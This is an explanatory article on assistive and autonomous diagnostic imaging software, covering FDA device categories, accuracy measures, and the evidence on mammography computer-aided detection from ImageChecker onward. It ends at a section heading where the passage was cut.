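# Assistive and Autonomous Diagnostic Imaging Software: Regulation, Safety and Trust

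## What separates software that assists a clinician from software that decides?

Diagnostic imaging software analyses medical images, such as mammograms, CT scans and photographs of the retina, for signs of disease. Regulators in the United States and Europe first approved it for mammography in 1998, according to *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine*. It highlighted areas that a radiologist might have overlooked. With most products, a clinician still reads the image, and the software produces a mark, a score or an alert. A smaller group, on the US market since 2018, issues results that people act on without a clinician reading the image. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both groups as medical devices. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs CE certification under the Medical Device Regulation.

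A screening mammogram can illustrate the difference between software that assists and software that decides. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes the usual process in Germany. The clinic takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

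Suppose the clinic adds software that draws a circle around a cluster of calcium specks in the left breast. The radiologist looks at the images and the circle, and decides whether the specks matter. If the software missed a tumour in the other breast, the radiologist still has a chance to see it. Now suppose the same images go to software that classifies and reports the examination as clearly normal. The woman receives a letter with the result, and no radiologist opens the images. A tumour that the software missed will go undetected until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

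Software is assistive if a qualified clinician also interprets the image before anyone acts on the result, and autonomous if no qualified clinician does so, whether for all cases or for a defined subset. This test separates these workflows and can classify other products too.

The word "qualified" matters because a clinician may handle a result without interpreting anything. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes diabetic eye screening in which a medical assistant photographs the retina, software grades the photographs, and a primary care provider with no training in eye disease passes on the result. An ophthalmologist examines the patients whom the software refers, but only after someone has acted on its output. Patients with a negative result, who may be 85 to 90% of those screened, return for new photographs the next year and never see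 the ophthalmologist.

Defining assistive software by whether a clinician interprets the image has a weakness, because even a glance counts as an interpretation. Eisemann and colleagues measured how long German radiologists spent reading mammograms when the software showed its result first. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified. Both count as assisted reading, but whether 16 seconds is long enough to catch a wrong tag has to be tested.

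### Why the output alone does not tell

Software is assistive when a clinician examines the image as well as the software's output, and autonomous when the clinic acts on the output alone. How much the output resembles a diagnosis is a poor guide to which kind it is. QuantX, a product for breast MRI, calculates a numerical index for a lesion from features of the image. The index can look like a diagnosis, but QuantX is assistive. Its manufacturer intended it as a second reader, as the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) explains in *From X-Rays to AI*, and the physician who sees the number also has the MRI scan open. Eye-screening software may print only an instruction to refer the patient or to rescreen in 12 months, but it is autonomous because the clinic relies on that instruction to decide whether to book an appointment.

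The same output can assist or decide, depending on what people do with it. Vara, a Berlin company, makes mammography software that sorts examinations into "normal", unclassified and highly suspicious. In a March 2025 product listing, Grand Challenge's *Vara*, the "normal" category served to pre-fill a report for the radiologist reading the case. Since September 2026 the company has also held a European certificate under which clinics may report an examination labelled "normal" without a radiologist reading it.

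### The categories of computer-aided software

Four categories of assistive tool share the abbreviation CAD, for computer-aided (or computer-assisted) detection or diagnosis. Their US legal definitions are in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. A typical output is a box around a shadow on a chest X-ray, with no indication of what the shadow is. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September 2026 DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for a CADe product that locates suspected abnormalities in the chest.

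Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) software characterises a lesion that someone has already found, for example with a score for suspicion of cancer such as the QuantX index. The name is misleading because, under the regulation, the clinical user makes the diagnosis and decides how to manage the patient.

Software that both marks a finding and grades it is CADe/x. It might outline a breast mass and show a suspicion score beside it. The FDA puts Therapixel's mammography product MammoScreen 2.0 in this category, in a letter reproduced by Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA device documents. People use the terms more loosely outside the regulations. Vara, in its own account of the field, calls products that do both CADx, though US rules would place them under CADe/x.

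Computer-aided triage (CADt) software changes the order in which clinicians read scans by sending notifications, such as an alert that a CT scan with a suspected brain haemorrhage is waiting. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Hall, 2026) describes a product that alerts radiologists to three-dimensional mammograms that may deserve a higher place on the worklist. Under the US definition, CADt software may not point to a location in the image or remove a case from the reading queue, so a clinician still interprets every scan. If the software fails to flag a haemorrhage, the scan waits its ordinary turn, and the delay can do harm.

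"Triage" has a second, nearly opposite meaning. In guidance it reissued in September 2022, the FDA described "computer-triage" devices as systems that reduce or eliminate some part of a clinician's care. Its example was software that identifies normal MRI scans so that no clinician needs to review them, which would be an autonomous tool. Vara's product name, "autonomous triage", uses this older sense of the word, so readers who see "triage" in a product description have to check whether a clinician still reviews the cases the software doesn't flag.

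Autonomous tools have no CAD abbreviation of their own. In the United States the established ones are the eye-screening products, which the eCFR lists as retinal diagnostic software devices. Hanhart and colleagues describe their output as binary: either the software has detected diabetic retinopathy that warrants referral, or it has not. (Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes.)

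### Second reader, concurrent reader, first reader

Software can enter the clinician's work at three points. As a second reader, it comes in after the clinician has interpreted the image unaided. The clinician then looks at the software's results and may change the interpretation. This is the most common arrangement, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasound for Pancreatic Disorders*. The FDA required it for early mammography software, which could show its marks only after the radiologist had finished a first review. This order protects the clinician's independence but requires a second look at the image.

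An ordinary CADe second reader shows its marks whether or not the clinician has already seen the finding. One feature of the Vara software in the German study shows an alert in fewer cases. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls the mammogram unsuspicious and the software has rated it highly suspicious. The alert suggests a location, which the radiologist accepts or rejects. Eisemann and colleagues report that the alert appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, under 1%, and that radiologists accepted the suggestion in 1,077 of them.

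A concurrent reader displays its marks during the clinician's first reading. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of software for finding lung nodules, describes this as a single reading performed together with the software's prompts. This saves the clinician a second look, but the marks appear before the clinician can form an opinion and may influence where the clinician looks.

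Software used as a first reader, or filter, analyses images before any clinician does. It is assistive if it only rearranges the worklist or drafts a report, and a clinician still reads every image. If it removes some images from the worklist, it is autonomous for those images.

In European breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, so programmes are interested in whether software could safely replace one of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. Such software does a job that a physician used to do, but it is still assistive as long as the other radiologist interprets every mammogram. The woman does, however, lose a second human opinion.

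### Autonomy for a subset of cases

A tool can be autonomous for some of its outputs and assistive for the rest. Vara (2026) states that clinics can let the company's certified product report examinations it classifies as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads every other examination. Many normal examinations fall outside the "clearly normal" group because the software's confidence in them is too low. Vara says about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, but in the German study an earlier version of the software tagged only 56.7% as normal.

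Letting software act alone only on cases it judges normal also limits which mistakes can reach a patient unchecked. The software can miss a cancer, but it cannot recall a healthy woman by itself because a radiologist reads every case it flags as doubtful. Eye-screening software acts alone on both normal and abnormal results, so a false alarm sends a patient to a specialist unnecessarily, and a missed case leaves diseased eyes unexamined for a year.

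### Measuring accuracy

The arguments over both kinds of tool rest on a few measures, all calculated by sorting cases into four groups. The invented counts below are for 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. This 1% prevalence is realistic, since *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography software, reports a prevalence of 0.71 to 1.22% for studies that included interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds.

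| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 80 (true positives, TP) | 396 (false positives, FP) | 476 |
| Software negative | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 9,504 (true negatives, TN) | 9,524 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who get a positive result: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer who get a negative result: TN / (TN + FP) = 9,504 / 9,900 = 96%.
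- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 476 = 16.8%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are right: TN / (TN + FN) = 9,504 / 9,524 = 99.8%.
- Recall rate is the number of women recalled for further tests divided by the number screened. If every positive result led to a recall, it would be 476 / 10,000 = 4.8%.

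With assistive tools, people decide whether the software's result leads to a recall. In the German study, the software withheld its "normal" tag from 43.3% of examinations. Radiologists sent 11.8% of all examinations to a consensus conference, and the programme recalled 4.2% of the women. A recall rate therefore describes the whole workflow, as does any sensitivity calculated from the final decisions. Standalone performance is the software's accuracy without a human reader. To learn how the software affects clinicians' performance, researchers run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without it.

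Researchers often enrich a test set with extra cancers, since a representative sample would contain very few. FDA scientists explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) that this doesn't affect sensitivity and specificity, provided that the enrichment changes only the proportion of diseased cases. Predictive values do change with prevalence. The software in the table would have a PPV of 95% in a test set where half the women had cancer, but in the screening population five of every six alarms are false.

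NPV can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a program look better than it is. A program that called all 10,000 mammograms normal would miss every cancer and still have an NPV of 99%, so even a figure of 99.8% means little unless the reader knows how rare the disease is.

Most of these figures also depend on the operating point. The software typically computes a score for each case, and the operating point is the threshold above which it calls the case positive. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold until only 5,700 of the 10,000 examinations count as negative, 2 of them from women with cancer, sensitivity rises to 98% and NPV to 99.96%, while specificity drops to 58% and PPV to about 2%. This threshold makes sense for filtering out clearly normal cases, since radiologists would read the other 4,300, but it would be unusable for deciding which women to recall because it would produce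 more than 4,000 false alarms. To compare products without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarises the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity over all possible thresholds but doesn't show whether a clinic has chosen a good one.

The German data give an idea of how many cancers a real filter misses. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged "normal". That is 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers in the whole study, and roughly one for every 5,800 "normal" tags. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, could count only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so the true number among the "normal" examinations is probably higher.

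### How the FDA classifies and admits devices

In the United States, the evidence a manufacturer must provide depends first on the device's intended use, meaning the general purpose for which the manufacturer offers it. Indications for use are narrower and name the disease and the patients. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue and whose label may add the indication of making incisions in the cornea. For imaging software, the choice of verb can be decisive. According to FDA documents that Innolitics reproduces, a dental product called Overjet Periapical Radiolucency Assist is meant "to aid in the detection" of dark areas around the roots of teeth and does not replace the dentist's own review. The eye-screening product AEYE-DS is indicated "to automatically detect" more than mild diabetic retinopathy.

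The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). General controls, such as registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice, apply to all three. Class II devices must also meet special controls. The FDA writes these requirements for each type of device, and they may cover testing, labelling or user training. For CADx software, for example, they include evidence that readers perform better with the device.

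Most imaging software reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. To get it, the manufacturer picks a predicate, a similar device already lawfully on the market, and shows the FDA that the new product is substantially equivalent in intended use, performance, safety and other respects. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. In April 2026 the agency denied a petition to exempt several types of CAD software from 510(k) clearance, citing variable performance and the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

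A product with no predicate cannot use that route and falls into class III by default, even if its risk is low. Congress created De Novo classification in 1997 to deal with this. If general and special controls can give reasonable assurance that the new device is safe and effective, the FDA places it in class I or II and writes a regulation for its type. Only the first product of a type needs a De Novo request, because later ones can cite it as their predicate. The FDA created the CADx category this way for QuantX in 2017, and the retinal category for IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic product, in 2018.

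Premarket approval is the most demanding route and the usual one for class III devices. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective using evidence about the device itself, without relying on its similarity to an earlier product.

CADe, CADx, CADe/x, CADt and retinal diagnostic software are all class II, so device class does not separate assistive tools from autonomous ones. The difference is in their eCFR definitions. Each of the four CAD definitions keeps a clinician involved, by leaving the decision to the clinical user, by stating that the software does not replace the clinician's review, or by forbidding the removal of cases from the queue. The definition of retinal diagnostic software has no such clause. Instead, the special controls require a label warning that the device provides a screening diagnosis only and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up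 care.

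## How did assistive imaging software reach the clinic, and did it help?

Researchers began analysing medical images by computer in the 1960s and pursued the work more intensively in the 1980s, according to RAPS. Mammography was a promising application because radiologists screening hundreds of mostly normal images for a handful of subtle abnormalities inevitably miss some. One common sign of early disease, a cluster of tiny calcium specks, is also bright and compact enough for a program to find. Researchers had published a method for detecting these clusters automatically by 1987, but a product took another eleven years to reach the US market.

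### ImageChecker and its approval

That product was the M1000 ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology of Los Altos, California. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database shows that the agency received the application in December 1997 and approved it on 26 June 1998. Mammograms were still on film, so the machine scanned each one with a laser to digitize it. SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* describes the equipment as a PC-based processor with a built-in neural network, and a reading station with a film conveyor, a light table and two monitors.

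The FDA approved ImageChecker, a CADe tool, as a second reader. After the usual first reading, the radiologist switched on the device, looked at the areas it highlighted on the monitors and checked them again on the original film.

The case for ImageChecker rested on the cancers that radiologists overlooked. In its announcement, FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers found by routine screening in the United States, radiologists missed another 20. About half of the missed cancers looked benign, and a mark from the software would do little for a radiologist who had seen the spot and judged it harmless. The other half had suspicious features that the radiologist had overlooked. The agency reported that in studies, ImageChecker raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. If both figures were right, the marks would help radiologists find roughly eight of every ten cancers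 they would otherwise overlook.

The evidence came from the manufacturer's own clinical studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, told the agency's advisory panel that the device could flag 31 to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review than radiologists were then identifying. The panel unanimously endorsed the device, as The Gray Sheet reported in *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

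Some of the research behind these hopes measured only what the software's marks could achieve. One study collected 1,083 screening mammograms that had led to a cancer diagnosis, together with 427 earlier mammograms. Panels of radiologists looked for cancers that were already visible on the earlier films, and the researchers checked whether the software marked them. A mark in the right place shows that the software could have helped, but not that a radiologist working through a day's screening would have acted on it. Elmore and Carney (2004), in *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, later described the difficulty of moving from the "retrospective, enriched test situations" used for FDA approval to screening in practice.

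Hologic (2008), which had by then acquired R2, repeated the second-reader rule in the manual for a later, digital version and compared the software to a spellchecker. It also warned users not to dismiss a suspicious finding just because the software hadn't marked it. The software missed some lesions, was better at finding calcifications than masses, and couldn't compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones.

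### Medicare payment and rapid uptake

Clinics were slow to buy the system at first. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. By April 2002, R2 had shipped more than 400 systems, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 passes three-million mark* (2002). The FDA had approved a rival system for marking mammograms, Second Look, that January, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002). R2 later developed a product for chest CT scans, which the FDA approved in July 2004 (FDA, *ImageChecker® CT CAD Software System*).

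CAD spread faster once Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, to pay for it. Coverage began in 2001 and the payment rose in 2002. Diagnostic Imaging, citing 2009 Medicare data, reported that insurers typically paid about $12 for CAD on top of roughly $81 for a film mammogram or $130 for a digital one. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Clinics could collect the fee whether or not CAD's marks changed anything, so the spread of CAD is poor evidence that it worked.

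### What happened in ordinary practice

Early results from clinics were encouraging. In 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey found almost 20% more cancers with CAD among 12,860 women screened over a year, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. In 2004, a larger study led by David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh found an increase of only 1.7%.

In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced ImageChecker during that time. The researchers compared results at those seven before and after the change. They also compared mammograms read with and without CAD across all 43 facilities, adjusting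 for differences among the women, the radiologists and the clinics.

At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. Biopsies increased by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily have been chance, because the facilities had only 156 cancer cases after adopting CAD. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer it found. Across all the facilities, the area under the ROC curve was lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919).

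The kind of cancer found also shifted. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, rose by 34%, while detection of invasive cancer fell by 12%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. DCIS often appears on a mammogram as calcifications, which the software was good at finding, so the pattern is at least what one would expect.

*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), a later and much larger study by Fenton's group, covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 from 684,956 women in seven states. Of 90 facilities, 25 had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. Specificity was again lower with CAD. The odds that a woman without cancer would get a negative result were 13% lower (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.89). Sensitivity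 for invasive cancer was about the same (odds ratio 0.96, 0.75 to 1.24). The invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller or less advanced, and had spread to the lymph nodes just as often. According to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*, Fenton and colleagues concluded that CAD, as clinics were using it, might have little or no effect on breast cancer deaths.

Both studies relied on film. The largest study of digital mammography came in 2015 from Constance Lehman, then at the University of Washington, and colleagues. They analysed 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The results were almost identical:

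| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 examinations | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. The extra false alarms seen in the film studies had disappeared, perhaps because the software had improved or radiologists had learned to ignore more of its marks, but there was still no benefit.

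Among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% versus 89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup. The radiologists also used CAD for a median of 93% of examinations, and the examinations they read without it may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study is stronger evidence that CAD brought no visible gain than that it did harm.

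CAD was routine by 2012, when 83% of screening mammograms in the registries that supplied Lehman's data were digital and read with it. Lehman and colleagues estimated that it cost more than $400 million a year nationally. In an editorial published with the study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for CAD, according to Imaging Technology News (2015).

### Why more marks did not mean better reading

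The number of false marks is a large part of the explanation. The 2008 Hologic manual lists three operating points for ImageChecker, which average 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 false marks per case. Even the strictest setting produces about 1,000 false marks for every 1,000 women screened. A radiologist working unaided would find cancer in only four or five of those women. With a 20% gain in sensitivity, the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, the marks would reveal about one more cancer. To find it, the radiologist has to look at a thousand or more marks and dismiss nearly all of them. Older versions produced more, and Lehman and colleagues put the number at between 2,000 and 4,000.

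*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, a small Italian experiment, had 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case, and marked 82% of the cases that had no cancer. With it, cancers identified rose from 32.2% of readings to 42.1%, but recalls of women without cancer also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more cases. The set included cancers that screening had already missed, so these rates would not apply in a clinic. But the results do show that the radiologists found more cancer partly by becoming more willing to recall.

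A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of marks may well dismiss a correct one. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, measured how often this happens. Eight radiologists read 300 film examinations, including 66 with cancers missed at the original screening. When the software correctly marked a missed cancer, the radiologists ignored the mark 71% of the time. With the software, their sensitivity still rose by 9.9% in relative terms, and their callback rate by 12.1%. Most of the software's potential benefit was lost when radiologists decided whether to act on its marks, a step that tests of the software alone leave out.

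Radiologists may also have used the marks in ways that the label warned against. In Yee, *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, Bonnie Rush, who ran a breast-imaging consultancy, described some radiologists looking at the marks before the images. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh suspected that radiologists had grown complacent as CAD improved and might have stopped following up subtle masses as carefully as they should, although the software was weaker on masses than on calcifications. An earlier reader study had similarly found that radiologists were less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal when the software left it unmarked. This resembles automation bias, though here the absence of a mark influences people.

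None of the large community studies recorded how individual radiologists used the marks, so misuse remains a plausible explanation that nobody has tested on those data. It is also a limited defense for the manufacturers. If many trained users depart from the instructions under ordinary pressure, patients don't receive the benefit that comes from following them.

### The case for CAD

On the day Fenton's first study appeared, Ridley (2007) collected objections from defenders of CAD in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Stephen Feig of the University of California, Irvine, saw the shift towards DCIS as a benefit, because most DCIS would progress to invasive disease. Fenton answered that the natural history of DCIS was poorly understood, and that many of these tumours might grow too slowly ever to cause problems. The verdict on CAD depends heavily on whether the software was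 finding cancer early, as Feig believed, or leading some women to treatment they didn't need.

Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist in Rochester, New York, objected that the radiologists using CAD were less experienced and still learning to respond to its marks. Fenton replied that the seven facilities had used it for an average of 18 months and that leaving out the first three months made little difference. Lehman's team later excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD and also found no change.

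Other critics noted that only 7% of the mammograms in the 2007 study had been read with CAD, and that the software was old. The second objection was harder to answer, because a study with years of follow-up will always describe software that manufacturers have since replaced. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, said of the 2011 study that its data ended in 2006 and the technology had changed since. Lehman's results answered the complaint about film, but the newest mammograms in that study were six years old when it appeared.

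AuntMinnie (2011) reported a deeper criticism from a conference in Berlin. Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist then at the University of Chicago, argued that comparing the number of cancers found before and after a clinic adopts CAD cannot show whether CAD works. Suppose 100 new cancers become detectable each year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but find all 20 at the next annual screening. Suppose CAD then halves the number missed.

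| | New cancers | Left from last year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Detection rises for one year and then returns to 100, because fewer undetected cancers remain from the year before. A study that compares long periods before and after adoption would therefore find almost no difference in detection, even though ten women a year now get their diagnosis a year earlier.

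The argument is sound for detection rates, and it weakens one of the main findings against CAD. It also partly applies to the sensitivity figures, because Lehman's team followed each woman only until her next screening mammogram or for 12 months, whichever came first. A cancer overlooked one year and caught at the next screening therefore didn't count as a miss. But Nishikawa also named a better measure, which is whether cancers are smaller and at an earlier stage when diagnosed, as they should be if CAD brings diagnoses forward. Fenton's 2011 study found no improvement in size, stage or spread to the lymph nodes for invasive cancer.

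Nishikawa preferred studies in which a radiologist records an opinion on each mammogram, then looks at the software's marks and records a second opinion. Pooled results from seven such studies showed a 9.3% relative increase in sensitivity and a 12.4% increase in recalls. Nishikawa acknowledged that radiologists who know the marks are coming may hurry the first reading, which would make the software look more useful than it is.

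The best evidence in favour of CAD came from a randomised trial in England, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). It tested whether one reader with CAD could match the two readers that British screening normally uses. Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both ways. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% against 3.4% for two readers. Small groups of women had only one kind of reading, which discouraged careless first readings because radiologists could not count on the software for every case.

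A practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, had made the same substitution in 2003. Matthew Gromet's review of its 231,221 mammograms found that CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. The results come from a single practice, and its nine radiologists were experienced mammographers, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

These findings conflict with Lehman's less than they seem to, because the English trial compared CAD with a second radiologist, while most American clinics had only one reader and added CAD to that reader's work. The trial also took place under supervision in three centres. Together, the studies suggest that CAD could help a careful reader in a well-run programme, but that the average American clinic did not get that benefit. In 2012, Radiology Today still described it as debatable whether the technology or its users were at fault.

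These results concern an older generation of software. ImageChecker looked for a limited set of features, such as clusters of bright spots and dense regions with radiating lines. Most current products use deep neural networks that learn from large collections of images, and many show the reader much less. For example, Therapixel's MammoScreen scores findings from 1 to 10 and by default displays only those scored 5 or higher, according to Innolitics' summary of an FDA document. In its reader study, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.769 to 0.798. Newer screening trials have tested modern software directly, and figures from the 2000s can't replace their results. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) had already predicted that CAD would become an increasingly important tool if its designers dealt with some neglected problems.

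### Scores, alerts and fracture boxes

For almost two decades after ImageChecker, assistive tools typically marked places on an image and left the rest to the radiologist. In 2017 and 2018, the FDA authorized three products that worked differently. Each went through De Novo classification and became the first device of a new type.

QuantX, the CADx tool for breast MRI from the Chicago company Quantitative Insights, came first, in July 2017. The radiologist selects a lesion, and the software outlines it and analyses its shape and how it takes up contrast dye. The software then shows a score for the lesion and a comparison with lesions whose diagnosis is already known. QuantX addresses cancers that a radiologist sees but mistakes for benign, a problem ImageChecker did not address. It does not score lesions that the radiologist overlooks.

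Viz.ai's ContaCT followed in February 2018 and was the first device of the CADt type. It analyses CT angiograms, scans that show the blood vessels of the brain, for signs that a clot has blocked a large artery. If it finds any, it sends an alert to the phone or tablet of a neurovascular specialist, who can open a preview of the images. The preview is not for diagnosis, so the specialist still has to review the full scan on a workstation. Meanwhile, the radiologist reads the scan as usual. The alert could save time, which matters because brain tissue dies while a stroke patient waits. A specialist who hears of the case early can prepare for treatment before the radiologist's report arrives.

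The CADe/x device type began in May 2018 with OsteoDetect, from Imagen Technologies. The software analyses wrist X-rays of adults for a break near the end of the radius, the forearm bone on the thumb side, and draws a box around the suspected fracture. Its intended users include clinicians in emergency departments, urgent care and primary care, as well as orthopaedic specialists. The clinician also examines the X-ray. ImageChecker, by contrast, was used by radiologists who had already read the image and would notice an obviously wrong mark. An emergency physician may know less about wrist X-rays than the people who trained the software, and is less well placed to overrule it.

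### The 2020 reclassification

These approvals left simpler software under stricter rules. From 2017, a company could sell software that scored how suspicious a breast lesion looked as a class II device. Software that only marked a spot on a mammogram was still class III and needed premarket approval, because ImageChecker had entered the market that way in 1998.

The FDA proposed to change this in 2018. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* reported the agency's reasoning that manufacturers could address the risk of false positives and false negatives by showing, for example in reader studies, that clinicians perform better with the software. The agency also said a lighter process would bring products to patients sooner.

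The FDA issued the final order in January 2020. It covered software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, and for lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays, according to Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. The regulation also lists breast lesions on ultrasound, as Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* shows. Software in the new class II category must not carry out triage or recommend a diagnosis. CADx and triage software already had their own class II types and fell outside the order. Special controls on testing and labelling replaced premarket approval, and ImageChecker moved to class II on 21 February 2020.

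The order allowed manufacturers to use the 510(k) route for new CADe products. It also placed a lot of weight on evidence that clinicians read better with the software. That is a more relevant test than counting correct marks, but improvements seen in experiments may not carry over to routine practice. Readers in experiments had also found more cancers with mammography CAD, but that gain did not appear in community practice.

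### How many products there are now

Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist at Kaiser Permanente in Los Angeles, and colleagues counted 1,430 devices on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices up to December 2025 (AuntMinnie, *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, July 2026). The agency's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of them, or 76.5%. The FDA authorised an average of 1.8 AI-enabled devices a year from 1995 to 2014, and 331 in 2025. Nearly all the listed devices (1,376) came through 510(k) clearance.

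The radiology total overstates the number of products that look for disease, because the panel also reviews software that improves image quality, takes measurements or outlines organs. The market is also split among many companies, and 502 of the 740 on the list have a single authorised device.

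## What must each kind of tool prove to the FDA?

Makers of assistive software generally have to show the FDA that clinicians do better with the software than without it. Makers of retinal diagnostic software, the established autonomous type, have to show that the software's own results are correct. The special controls in Title 21 of the eCFR specify these requirements for each device type. Section numbers below refer to that title.

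| Type and section | User | Output | Evidence | Required warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADx, 892.2060 | A "clinical user", who makes the diagnosis and decides on care | Information about a lesion already identified on the image | Better reader performance in the intended population; standalone results | Situations in which the software may fail or underperform, such as poor images or certain groups of patients |
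| CADe, 892.2070 | Clinicians interpreting the image; a qualified radiologist's review is still necessary | Marks or highlights on the image; no triage or recommended diagnosis | Better reader performance; standalone performance | Same as CADx |
| CADt, 892.2080 | A designated list of clinicians | An alert that a time-sensitive image is waiting | Effective triage, for example a shorter time to review; standalone results | Same as CADx |
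| CADe/x, 892.2090 | A clinical user, who still makes a complete review | Presence, location and characteristics of a finding | Better detection or diagnosis by readers who match the intended users; standalone results, including accuracy of location | Same as CADx |
| Retinal diagnostic software, 886.1100 | No profession named; the manufacturer must provide training in taking good images | A screening result for a retinal disease | Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV under expected conditions of use; variation between users and cameras; a test of the training | Do not screen for other diseases; the result is a screening diagnosis only, so advise follow-up; the device does not treat disease; some factors spoil images |

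None of the five sections sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity. The manufacturer proposes the tests, and FDA reviewers judge whether the results are good enough. In a 510(k) submission, they do so by comparing the product with its predicate. All four CAD sections require a test set with enough cases to estimate performance in each important group, such as patients with a second disease or images from a particular make of scanner.

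Of the CAD sections, only the CADe/x section requires the test readers to resemble the intended users in clinical training, certification and years of experience. A company that wants to sell fracture software to emergency departments therefore can't rely on a study of senior radiologists. The other CAD sections require the label to describe the intended user. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) complained that FDA documents have sometimes described users ambiguously. Some descriptions don't distinguish the physician who interprets the image from other staff who handle the software.

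The required warnings also differ. Those on a CAD product describe when the software may fail, which helps a clinician decide how much weight to give a mark or score. The warnings for retinal software explain what the result means. A patient with a negative result for diabetic retinopathy may still have glaucoma, and the staff who hand over the result may not know that the software does not check for it.

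### Why the tests differ

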